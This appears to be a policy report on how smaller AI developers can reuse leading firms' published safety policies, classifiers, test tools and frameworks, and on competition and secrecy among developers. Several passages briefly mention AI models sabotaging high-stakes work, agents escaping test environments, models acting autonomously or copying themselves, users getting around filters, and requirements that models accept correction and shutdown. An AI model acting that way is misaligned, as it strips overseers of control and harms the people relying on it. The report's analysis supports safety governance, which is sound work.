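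OpenAI calls the pack a starting point, does not guarantee safety, and says the policies do not show the full extent of its internal rules. It tells developers to adapt them and to add other safeguards, such as user controls and monitoring. The policy on dangerous activities refers cases that overlap with self-harm to "the relevant policy domain", but none of the six policies is about self-harm, so a developer has to write or find one. This gap matters more because OpenAI released the pack while it faced lawsuits from the families of young people who had died after long interactions with ChatGPT, as The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reports.

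OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the model handles only text. The report's language tests cover chat, which is not the model's purpose, so a firm with Portuguese-speaking users would have to test for itself how well the model classifies Portuguese text.

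McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the classifier scored 46.3 per cent and GPT-5 43.2 per cent in OpenAI's internal test with several policies at once. An answer counted only if the label was right under every policy, so these scores understate accuracy on individual policies. With seven policies, a classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time on each, independently, would score 48 per cent. Still, the result is a good reason to apply one policy at a time. OpenAI's guide also suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, but its own policy on dangerous activities runs to more than 800 words, so adopters should test a shorter version.

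There seems to be no public account of a company using the pack in a product. ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the classifier. In April 2026, three weeks after the release, ROOST's *Office Hours* (2026) still listed getting people to use the policies as a next step. The notes also describe the policies as fairly generic examples and mention that a model wrote the test messages, so good results on those messages do not prove that a filter will work on messages from real teenagers.

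The classifier itself has attracted more interest. In June 2026, OpenAI's download page for the smaller version showed 59,013 downloads in a month. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action* describes an event where outside developers tried the classifier on tasks such as checking transcribed speech. But one team can download a model many times, and may be using it with a policy on spam rather than the pack. Companies also have little reason to announce which filter they use, so the pack may have users nobody has heard of. Still, OpenAI cannot yet cite it as proof that publishing such material makes smaller developers' products safer.

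### Principles, rulebooks and testing tools

In an earlier effort, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, jointly published best practices in 2022 for any organisation that builds or deploys language models. They recommended that providers forbid harmful uses and enforce the ban, for instance with content filters and limits on how often a customer can use the model. They also advised providers to evaluate their models, document known weaknesses, build diverse teams and disclose what they learn about safety. Anthropic and Google supported the effort. VentureBeat found the recommendations rather abstract and noted that nobody could enforce them. A small firm could use them as a list of things to consider, but it would have to write every filter and test itself. Smaller developers can also help write such guidance, as Cohere did.

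OpenAI's Model Spec is much more specific about how a model should answer. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put it into the public domain under CC0, so a small firm can copy its rules and examples into its own instructions. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves out most of how OpenAI trains for it. With the essay, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, test scenarios for checking a model's answers against the Spec. A firm that changes a rule also needs to change the matching test, or its model will lose marks for following the new rule.

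Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 under CC0. The document gives more space to reasons than to rules, and Anthropic uses it in training. A small firm can borrow the reasoning for its own policy, but pasting the text into a prompt does not reproduce the training.

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code takes priority over instructions from the business that operates the model, which take priority over the user's. Neither the business nor the user can override its bans on matters such as weapons and child sexual abuse, or its requirement that models accept correction and shutdown. Microsoft asked for comments for six weeks and planned to apply a revised version from 2027. It had not yet trained any model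 on the code, so a smaller developer that adopted the draft in 2026 would be copying rules that Microsoft had not tried.

The plan for testing may prove more useful than the rules. Microsoft picked out 15 basic behaviours and broke each into smaller features that a tester can score, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One test checks whether a model that has to stop halfway through a file transfer leaves the completed part alone. A small firm can write such tests for its own product in an afternoon. Microsoft concedes that some of the behaviours conflict and that it is still unclear how to measure human wellbeing.

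Testing tools don't include rules for how a model should behave. Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets an engineer combine a set of questions, a way of putting them to a model and a method of scoring the answers. With Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, the engineer describes a situation in ordinary language. One model then simulates the users and tools, and another scores how the tested model behaved. Both programs are free and open source, so a developer mainly needs computing power and time to read transcripts, because the scoring model also makes mistakes.

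| Publication | Terms | What a small firm can do without further help | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint best practices (2022) | Free to read | Check that it has considered the main subjects | Every rule, filter and test |
| Model Spec | CC0 | Copy and edit rules and examples; run OpenAI's test scenarios | A way to make its model follow the rules |
| Claude's constitution | CC0 | Borrow reasons and wording for its own policy | Specific rules, tests and training |
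| Microsoft's draft code | Check before copying | Compare its own rules with Microsoft's; imitate the tests | Evidence that the rules work |
| Teen Safety Policy Pack | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Filter text on six subjects and test the filter | Real test messages, reviewers and a policy on self-harm |
| Inspect | Open source | Run existing tests and build new ones | A judgement about which results are acceptable |
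| Petri | Open source | Try out many situations automatically | Situations that fit its product, and people to read transcripts |

### A company of 20 people

Suppose a company of 20 people sells a homework-help app to secondary schools. Its engineers took an open-weight model and trained it further on school lessons. Students aged 13 to 18 exchange 100,000 messages a day with the model. The company has six engineers and a former teacher who writes its policies, but no security specialist.

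The company could adopt the organisational parts of a leading developer's framework almost unchanged. It could make one person responsible for safety tests, decide in advance which results would delay a release, publish its policy with a record of changes, and let employees report problems anonymously. Anonymity is hard to keep among 20 people, however.

A smaller developer needs the capability tests in a simpler form. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the most capable ones. Such a company can rely on cheap public tests if its model scores below a chosen limit on general ability, scores below further limits on weapons-related biology, hacking and AI research, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the company starts a fuller programme with expert tests and stronger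 security.

METR leaves the limits blank but gives reference scores. For instance, human experts scored 79 per cent on LAB-Bench's questions about laboratory protocols, and GPT-4o scored 57.4 per cent. Most of these scores come from 2024 models, and a good 2026 open-weight model would probably beat many of them. If the study company set its limits at those scores, it would have to start the expensive programme before it had trained anything.

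It makes more sense for the study company to check whether its own training has made the model more dangerous than the original, which anyone can download. METR's template sometimes allows a company to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing it with a model that others have already tested. Algebra lessons are unlikely to teach a model about pathogens, but further training can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The engineers can put the same 300 harmful requests to both versions. If the original refuses 290 and the adapted model only 240, they have damaged a safeguard and should repair it before release.

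The study company cannot afford other parts of a framework. METR's template includes trials in which people without expertise attempt harmless stand-ins for weapons work, with and without the model's help. It also requires models that could automate AI research to be secured against the most determined state hackers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) depends on advice from outside experts and on open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for dangers nobody has listed. Some of this would also be wasted on the study company. Criminals can already download the original model, so locking up a copy would not keep it from them. The company should spend its security budget on protecting the students' conversations.

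A smaller company that builds on another developer's model depends on that developer to address the most serious dangers. Its most important safety decision may be choosing a model whose developer has published thorough test results.

The Teen Safety Policy Pack suits this company far better. Checking every message against each of the six policies requires 600,000 runs a day. Design for Online's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists a price of 7.5 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. If a policy takes up 1,200 tokens, a message 100 and the classifier's answer 300, the company would pay about $112 a day, or $3,400 a month. OpenAI recommends using a faster filter to pick out the relevant messages first. If this filter passed on 5 per cent of them, the bill would fall to about $170 a month plus the cost of the filter, but the classifier would not check any dangerous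 messages that the filter missed.

Staff time would cost more than computing. Suppose that one message in 1,000 breaks a policy, and that the system catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless messages. Each day it would flag 90 dangerous messages and 999 harmless ones. At a minute each, reading them all would take 18 hours. If the company blocked them automatically, about a thousand legitimate messages a day would go unanswered, many presumably from students with biology or chemistry homework. The company would probably have to block only the clearest cases, review a sample of the rest and let the former teacher rewrite the policy until the number of false alarms was tolerable.

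### When a copied rule does not fit

The former teacher would need to know why OpenAI chose the rules it did. The Model Spec, for example, includes a model answer in which the assistant helps a user with a business plan for a tobacco company without lecturing them on ethics. OpenAI's reason is respect for users' intellectual freedom, which makes sense in a general assistant for adults. In an app for 13-year-olds, the same answer would look odd, and schools might reasonably object to it.

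OpenAI also lists keeping its own "license to operate" among its three goals for the Spec. A company that serves much of the world's public and faces close political scrutiny may avoid a topic because one bad answer could bring new regulation. A small firm with a few hundred business customers has less to fear from such an answer, and if it copies the caution, it may turn away people it could have helped.

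Strict rules can also do harm in the wrong setting. The pack's policy on dangerous activities treats advice on how to do something risky more safely as a violation, because the advice might encourage a teenager to try it. A counselling service for teenagers who already take drugs may want to give that kind of advice. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, Microsoft wants its models to fail a task if completing it would break a rule. That is sensible when a person can pick up the task later. But if an AI booking agent stops after charging the customer and before reserving the seat, the firm needs ordinary software to refund the money, which a rule about the model doesn't cover.

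The newest version of a guideline can be the wrong one for a smaller developer to copy. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation. OpenAI says its current models learn to do this in training, so they no longer need the advice. A firm with an older or weaker open-weight model may still need it, and would have to go back to an earlier version of the Spec to find it.

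## How far other developers have followed published safety frameworks

A published framework can affect other developers even if none of them copies its text. When Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped to start what Anthropic (2026) calls a "race to the top", in which a company that announces stricter safeguards puts pressure on its rivals to match them. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which companies drop safeguards because they fear losing to a competitor that has fewer.

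Pressure to publish a safety policy works mostly on rivals that compete for the same customers, staff and political goodwill, and that would look careless if they published nothing. Other companies may already want a policy and be glad of an example to work from. A company like Cohere would probably find an example more useful than pressure. On the web page that lists the versions of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the more modest aim of offering an example that others could draw on when they wrote their own.

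### Who published, and when

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Three frameworks already existed, and nine more followed.

| Developer | First version | Months after Anthropic's | Before or after Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Before |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Before |
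| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Before, by a few days |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | About 10 | After |
| Magic | July 2024 | 10 | After |
| Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | After |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 | After |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | About 17 | After |

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. This is accurate for OpenAI but a stretch for Google DeepMind, which took eight months. Google DeepMind also published its framework so close to the summit that it probably knew what governments were about to ask for, which makes the framework weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence.

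*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, updated in March 2026, counts twelve published safety frameworks, the same number METR counted in December 2025. By then, about a year had passed without a thirteenth. Any newer frameworks may be a response to the law more than to Anthropic's example, because California and other jurisdictions have begun to require them.

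Four of the twelve publishers, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, are smaller developers. Magic is an American start-up that builds models for programming, Naver is a South Korean internet company, and G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Naver and G42 are small only compared with a company like Google. The four borrowed very different amounts from the leading developers. METR looked for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for the trained model and a schedule for tests. G42's framework has all nine, Magic's has seven, Naver's has five and Cohere's has four.

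Cohere deliberately excluded from its framework the risk that a model might act autonomously or copy itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) quotes Cohere's reason, which is that studies of such abilities are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere published a framework, as the leading developers had, but rejected part of what they put in theirs. Whether that counts as following their example depends on whether one thinks they chose the right risks.

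Stelling and colleagues name six of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a framework: Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI in China. They list IBM and Samsung neither among the companies with a framework nor among those without one. Among the other eighteen, all eight large companies published a framework, but only four of the ten smaller ones did.

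Few Chinese developers have published safety frameworks. Besides the three that signed at Seoul but did not publish a framework, Stelling and colleagues mention Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did neither. In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. These cover matters such as testing models for weaknesses and protecting data, but are less specific than the published frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a framework with risk thresholds in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI.

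These gaps also affect smaller firms elsewhere. Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI all release open-weight models. If the homework-help company in the last section adapted one of these, it would find no framework explaining how the developer had dealt with the most serious dangers.

### What made companies publish

Anthropic cannot take all the credit even for the early frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI released its framework a month after the summit. Based on the dates, it may have been responding to Anthropic, METR's arguments, the government or its own staff's concerns.

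Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared around the Paris summit in February 2025, the deadline set at Seoul. A company that was only responding to Anthropic's example had no reason to wait until then. Every company on METR's list has signed the Seoul commitments. This does not prove that signing led them to publish, since companies willing to sign may have been willing to publish anyway, but the timing makes it likely that the deadline had some effect.

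Companies probably published safety frameworks partly because they expected regulation. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and experts were drafting the accompanying code of practice while companies prepared for the Paris AI summit. California enacted its law in September 2025, after all twelve companies had published at least a draft, so that law is more likely to explain later revisions than the decision to publish.

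Most likely, Anthropic and METR provided the template and governments got most companies to adopt it by setting a deadline. If so, competitive pressure in the narrow sense explains at most OpenAI's framework and perhaps Google DeepMind's. Publishing still helped, because the officials who negotiated the Seoul commitments could point to working examples instead of inventing a policy themselves. A leading developer that hopes to influence smaller ones may therefore achieve more by giving governments something to build on than by waiting for competitors to follow out of embarrassment.

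### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

A company can publish a framework and then ignore it. The broadest evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns eight earlier voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained in 2023. They covered red-teaming, information sharing, security for model weights (the trained parameters), rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on major problems such as climate change. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

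*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if they found public evidence. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

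Companies scored 53.3 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13.3 per cent (four points). The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues say the earlier group may have had more time to publish evidence, but they think its business practices probably already suited the commitments better.

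The individual scores support their explanation. Inflection, the only small company in the July group, scored 36.7 per cent, the same as Stability AI, Scale AI, Palantir and Adobe in the September group. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4 per cent. These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Signing early did not seem to help a small company. Resources alone don't explain the results either, since Apple had more than enough to score higher.

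Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average score for this commitment is 17 per cent in the study's abstract but 22.9 per cent in its results section. Only the lower figure can be right, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest score, 66.7 per cent, and the two other companies with any points can have had at most 33.3 per cent each. The average across all sixteen is therefore at most 16.7 per cent, which rounds to 17.

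Some low scores for smaller companies reflect commitments that did not suit their business. Wang and colleagues point out that the same commitments applied to companies with very different businesses, including some that hardly train models and have few weights to protect. They recommend tailoring commitments to a company's place in the supply chain. The poor fit could also raise a score. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they had no model that produced either.

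Information sharing is closest to what a smaller competitor would want from a leading one. All sixteen companies belonged to some forum for sharing information, but Wang and colleagues could confirm for only seven that the forum passed on information about risks, mostly because those seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum publishes technical reports that anyone can read, but its members also learn things from one another that outsiders do not.

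The study measures public evidence, so a company with good practices and few publications would score badly. Only one of the commitments required companies to publish what they had done. The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether signing changed what companies did, and OpenAI might have done most of the 25 things without signing.

### How much the frameworks promise

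Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company makes the decisions. A framework could score from zero for no mention of a criterion to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise counted for more than a phrase such as "we may consider".

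Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Among the smaller developers, G42 scored 24 per cent, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8, the lowest overall. The median was 18 per cent. G42's third place should be treated with caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework.

Low scores are unsurprising when the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. A more useful benchmark is the best score that any company has achieved on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues combined these scores using the usual weights and got 54 per cent, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. A company could in principle reach 54 per cent by copying commitments that its competitors have already made.

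How much a company could improve by copying its peers varies by subject. On governance, which includes audits, board oversight and protection for employees who report problems, a company that copied the best of every peer would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20. Banks and nuclear operators have long used such arrangements, and an AI company could adopt them now. On risk analysis, the same company would score only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that nobody may yet have good methods for this. If so, a smaller developer can't find them in anyone's framework.

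Leading developers could also copy from others. Stelling and colleagues regard Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as leading in capability, but other companies scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Naver leaves the final decision on a risky system to its board or the board's risk committee, whereas most frameworks leave the chief executive considerable discretion. Such promises may be easier to make when a company is unlikely to build models that would test them.

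The scores measure written promises, so a company can score well without keeping them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The criteria also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company could get full marks for defining a threshold that is far too high. The 54 per cent score is for a combination of the best clauses from twelve companies, which no company has tried to run as a single policy.

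Frameworks can also become weaker. In February 2025, xAI's draft included specific capability thresholds and outside testing of its safeguards. The final version in August omitted those thresholds and said only that xAI might share material with outside testers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good reasons for such changes, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

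### Steven Adler's objection

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported his departure and his description of the race towards AGI as a "very risky gamble". Adler accepts that competition makes some products safer. If a model is unreliable, customers complain and the developer hurries to fix it, and once one company has a remedy, its rivals need one too. But he argues that a race to the top can push developers to be safer without ensuring that every relevant developer adopts practices that are safe enough. His example is Meta, which published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, a gap he considers slow if the companies were racing.

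Customers also notice only some faults. They can tell when a chatbot flatters them or gets a sum wrong, but not whether its developer has properly tested its ability to help someone make biological weapons. Competition for customers will therefore probably do the least to reduce the dangers that frameworks mainly address.

The strength of the objection depends on how harm would occur. If each careless developer adds a separate amount of harm, every company that improves its practice reduces the total, and twelve frameworks are much better than one. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, partial adoption achieves less. For example, if each of 20 developers independently had a 90 per cent chance of adopting safe enough practices, the chance that all 20 would do so would be only about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

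Defenders of Anthropic can reply that the company never claimed a race to the top would be enough, as Adler concedes. Anthropic also hoped from the beginning that voluntary policies would inform laws, and it can point out that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. Adler also wants the law to set minimum standards for the race. The remaining disagreement is about how hard the companies have worked for such laws. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that AI companies stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

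Magic or Naver could reasonably argue that a company with less dangerous models has less need of a framework. This argument is a weaker defence of Meta's delay, because Meta released several open-weight Llama models during those 17 months, and a developer can't recall such a model if it later turns out to be dangerous.

There is some evidence that customers reward principled behaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But this was a widely reported dispute with the government, so it is weak evidence that anyone would choose a model because its developer had a better safety framework.

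### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its mind about how much one company could promise alone and dropped the commitment in Version 3.

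According to Williams and Freund, the pledge had an escape clause from the start. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause to let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct that impression.

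Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to society comes from all developers together, so if a careful company paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

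Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Some of the strictest safeguards were more than any single company could implement. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights, which would protect them against the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

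Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every developer of highly capable models should do. Later versions adjust some thresholds but keep this division.

| When models can… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
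| help expert-backed teams make new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist most state hackers |
| sabotage high-stakes work that depends on them | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that they will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
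| automate the work of top research teams | Carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and submit its reports to outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, thieves, malicious employees and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists safety goals that the company does not guarantee to meet but will publicly grade itself on. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it went ahead with them, though Anthropic may redact some passages.

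Three further commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, all still in place in the July 2026 version, depend on competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their level of protection and delay development until it does. If any competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model.

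The condition about all competitors also illustrates Adler's point, because a single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match the rest. The promise to adopt better safeguards is more encouraging for smaller developers because it doesn't depend on a competitor's size. Cohere or Mistral could raise Anthropic's standards by inventing a cheap and effective safeguard, but they would have to publish convincing evidence that it worked. This gives smaller developers their own reason to be open.

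Anthropic kept the option of pausing, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified in April that the company would strongly consider pausing even where none of these commitments applied. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company sometimes stops when it thinks it must. But competitors and the public can't hold a company to an option as they can to a pledge.

The policy addresses smaller developers in little more than a footnote. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which companies have to justify the safety of their models, and that these third parties make "an effort to spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden". This protects smaller developers from excessive demands but doesn't help them comply with reasonable safety requirements.

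In one respect, version 3 of Anthropic's policy is harder for smaller developers to use than earlier versions. The earlier policy listed specific controls for each level of danger, which a small security team could work through. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and recommends a "strong argument" for safety instead, though it admits that developers may disagree widely about what a good one looks like. A company with three safety researchers will probably prefer a list, because it is less able than one with several hundred to work out what a strong argument requires.

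### How other companies may respond

Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3. They argue that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have sent a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. They were less worried about this than some critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

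Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the details. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use. Its Risk Reports also cover some models it uses only internally. The reports give reasons for Anthropic's decisions, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. Williams and Freund would rather have a company admit what it can't do than leave in place a promise it expects to break. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

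The concern about other companies is most relevant to the race to the top. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so some may treat its retreat as permission to weaken their own, particularly their conditions for pausing, and may not add anything like a Risk Report. Deleting a commitment takes little effort, whereas a thorough report takes months of work and would be especially hard for companies with few safety staff.

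Other developers could also copy the better parts of version 3, and Williams and Freund hope that they will publish roadmaps and Risk Reports. But if a developer strengthened or weakened its framework, it would be hard to tell whether it was following Anthropic. xAI weakened its framework six months before version 3 appeared, and Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measured their risks relative to those of competitors. Companies that do this can all lower their standards by pointing to one another, even if no single company leads the way.

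## Competitive secrecy and the effect of sharing on a race

A company can want its rivals to be careful and still refuse to tell them how it makes its own models safe. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, design, hardware, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, without saying which details it held back for which reason. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change.

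OpenAI was more open about testing. The same report described how more than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous behaviour, and it printed answers from an early version of the model beside those of the released one. OpenAI also gave away Evals, a program for testing language models. Competitors could therefore learn what to look for in a model without learning how to build GPT-4. The case for secrecy depends largely on how often a company can share what it knows about testing without revealing how to build its models.

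### Why companies withhold safety knowledge

Leading developers have five main reasons to withhold safety knowledge. It may help rivals build more capable models, it may help attackers, it may be a trade secret, it may expose the company to lawsuits, and it may be why customers choose the company's product.

Capability spillover occurs when published safety knowledge also helps a rival build more capable models. This has happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the method so that models would do what people wanted. In 2022, OpenAI published a paper on using it to make models follow instructions. Anyone who read the paper for its safety lessons also learned how to make a far better product, since people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model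 trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty separating safety information from commercially sensitive information in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. A description of the newest alignment techniques, which make a model act as its developer intends, could count as either, and the paper does not propose an exact boundary.

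Most published guidelines are easier to classify. One way is to ask whether a rival with no interest in safety would still want to read them. Such a rival would have studied the 2022 paper closely, but would have no use for a policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers or a rule about who may delay a release. Tests of dangerous abilities fall in between, because a developer can also train a model to do well on them.

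Anthropic had better grounds to worry about spillover in November 2026, when METR published a review of how fast the company was improving its models. METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

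An explanation of what speeds up AI research would help almost anyone speed it up. But Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to withhold that explanation even if nobody had been worried about safety. As with GPT-4, outsiders can't tell which reason led to the decision.

Publication can also help attackers. If a company publishes the exact wording of its filter's rules, people can look for harmful requests that fall just outside them, and if anyone can download the filter, they can test attacks on it in private. Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. AI filters have no equivalent of a key, and people keep finding ways around them, so hiding the details gives a developer some extra time. This is a good reason to hold back working attacks and the details of an unrepaired weakness, but a poor one for hiding that the weakness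 exists, because attackers may find it anyway, and a smaller developer with the same weakness can't repair a problem it doesn't know about.

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An owner who publishes it permanently loses the protection, so company lawyers are cautious even about details of doubtful value. A cheap way to train a better filter may well qualify as a trade secret. A warning that agents can escape from a common type of test environment is valuable as a secret only if the company benefits from its competitors' accidents.

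Legal risk can be a more immediate worry. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it entered a quiet period, when American securities rules restrict what a company says about itself. The AI commentator thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that if Anthropic released an important technical number just after the sale, investors could ask why the sale documents had left it out, and might sue. He expected the quiet period to end on 14 December, so it could excuse a delay of a few weeks, but the fear of lawsuits might last much longer. Incident reports carry a similar risk, since anyone harmed in the incident may use the report to prove negligence.

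A company with a reputation for safety may also not want to help others catch up. But customers rarely notice how well a developer tests for the worst dangers, so keeping the method secret does little to attract them. A bank choosing between two models will probably trust a developer that publishes evidence more than one that only claims to be careful. The worry is more reasonable for features that customers notice, such as a filter that rarely blocks harmless questions. Even there, secrecy is hard to reconcile with hopes for a race to the top, because rivals need to see a practice to match it.

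### When documentation lowers costs

Companies may overestimate how much openness would harm them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that documenting how a company manages risk can make AI development both safer and cheaper.

Part of the argument is legal. American courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, and common practice does not settle the question. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI standard can carry legal weight before any law requires it. A developer that has recorded which risks it considered and why it chose its safeguards can more easily show that it acted reasonably.

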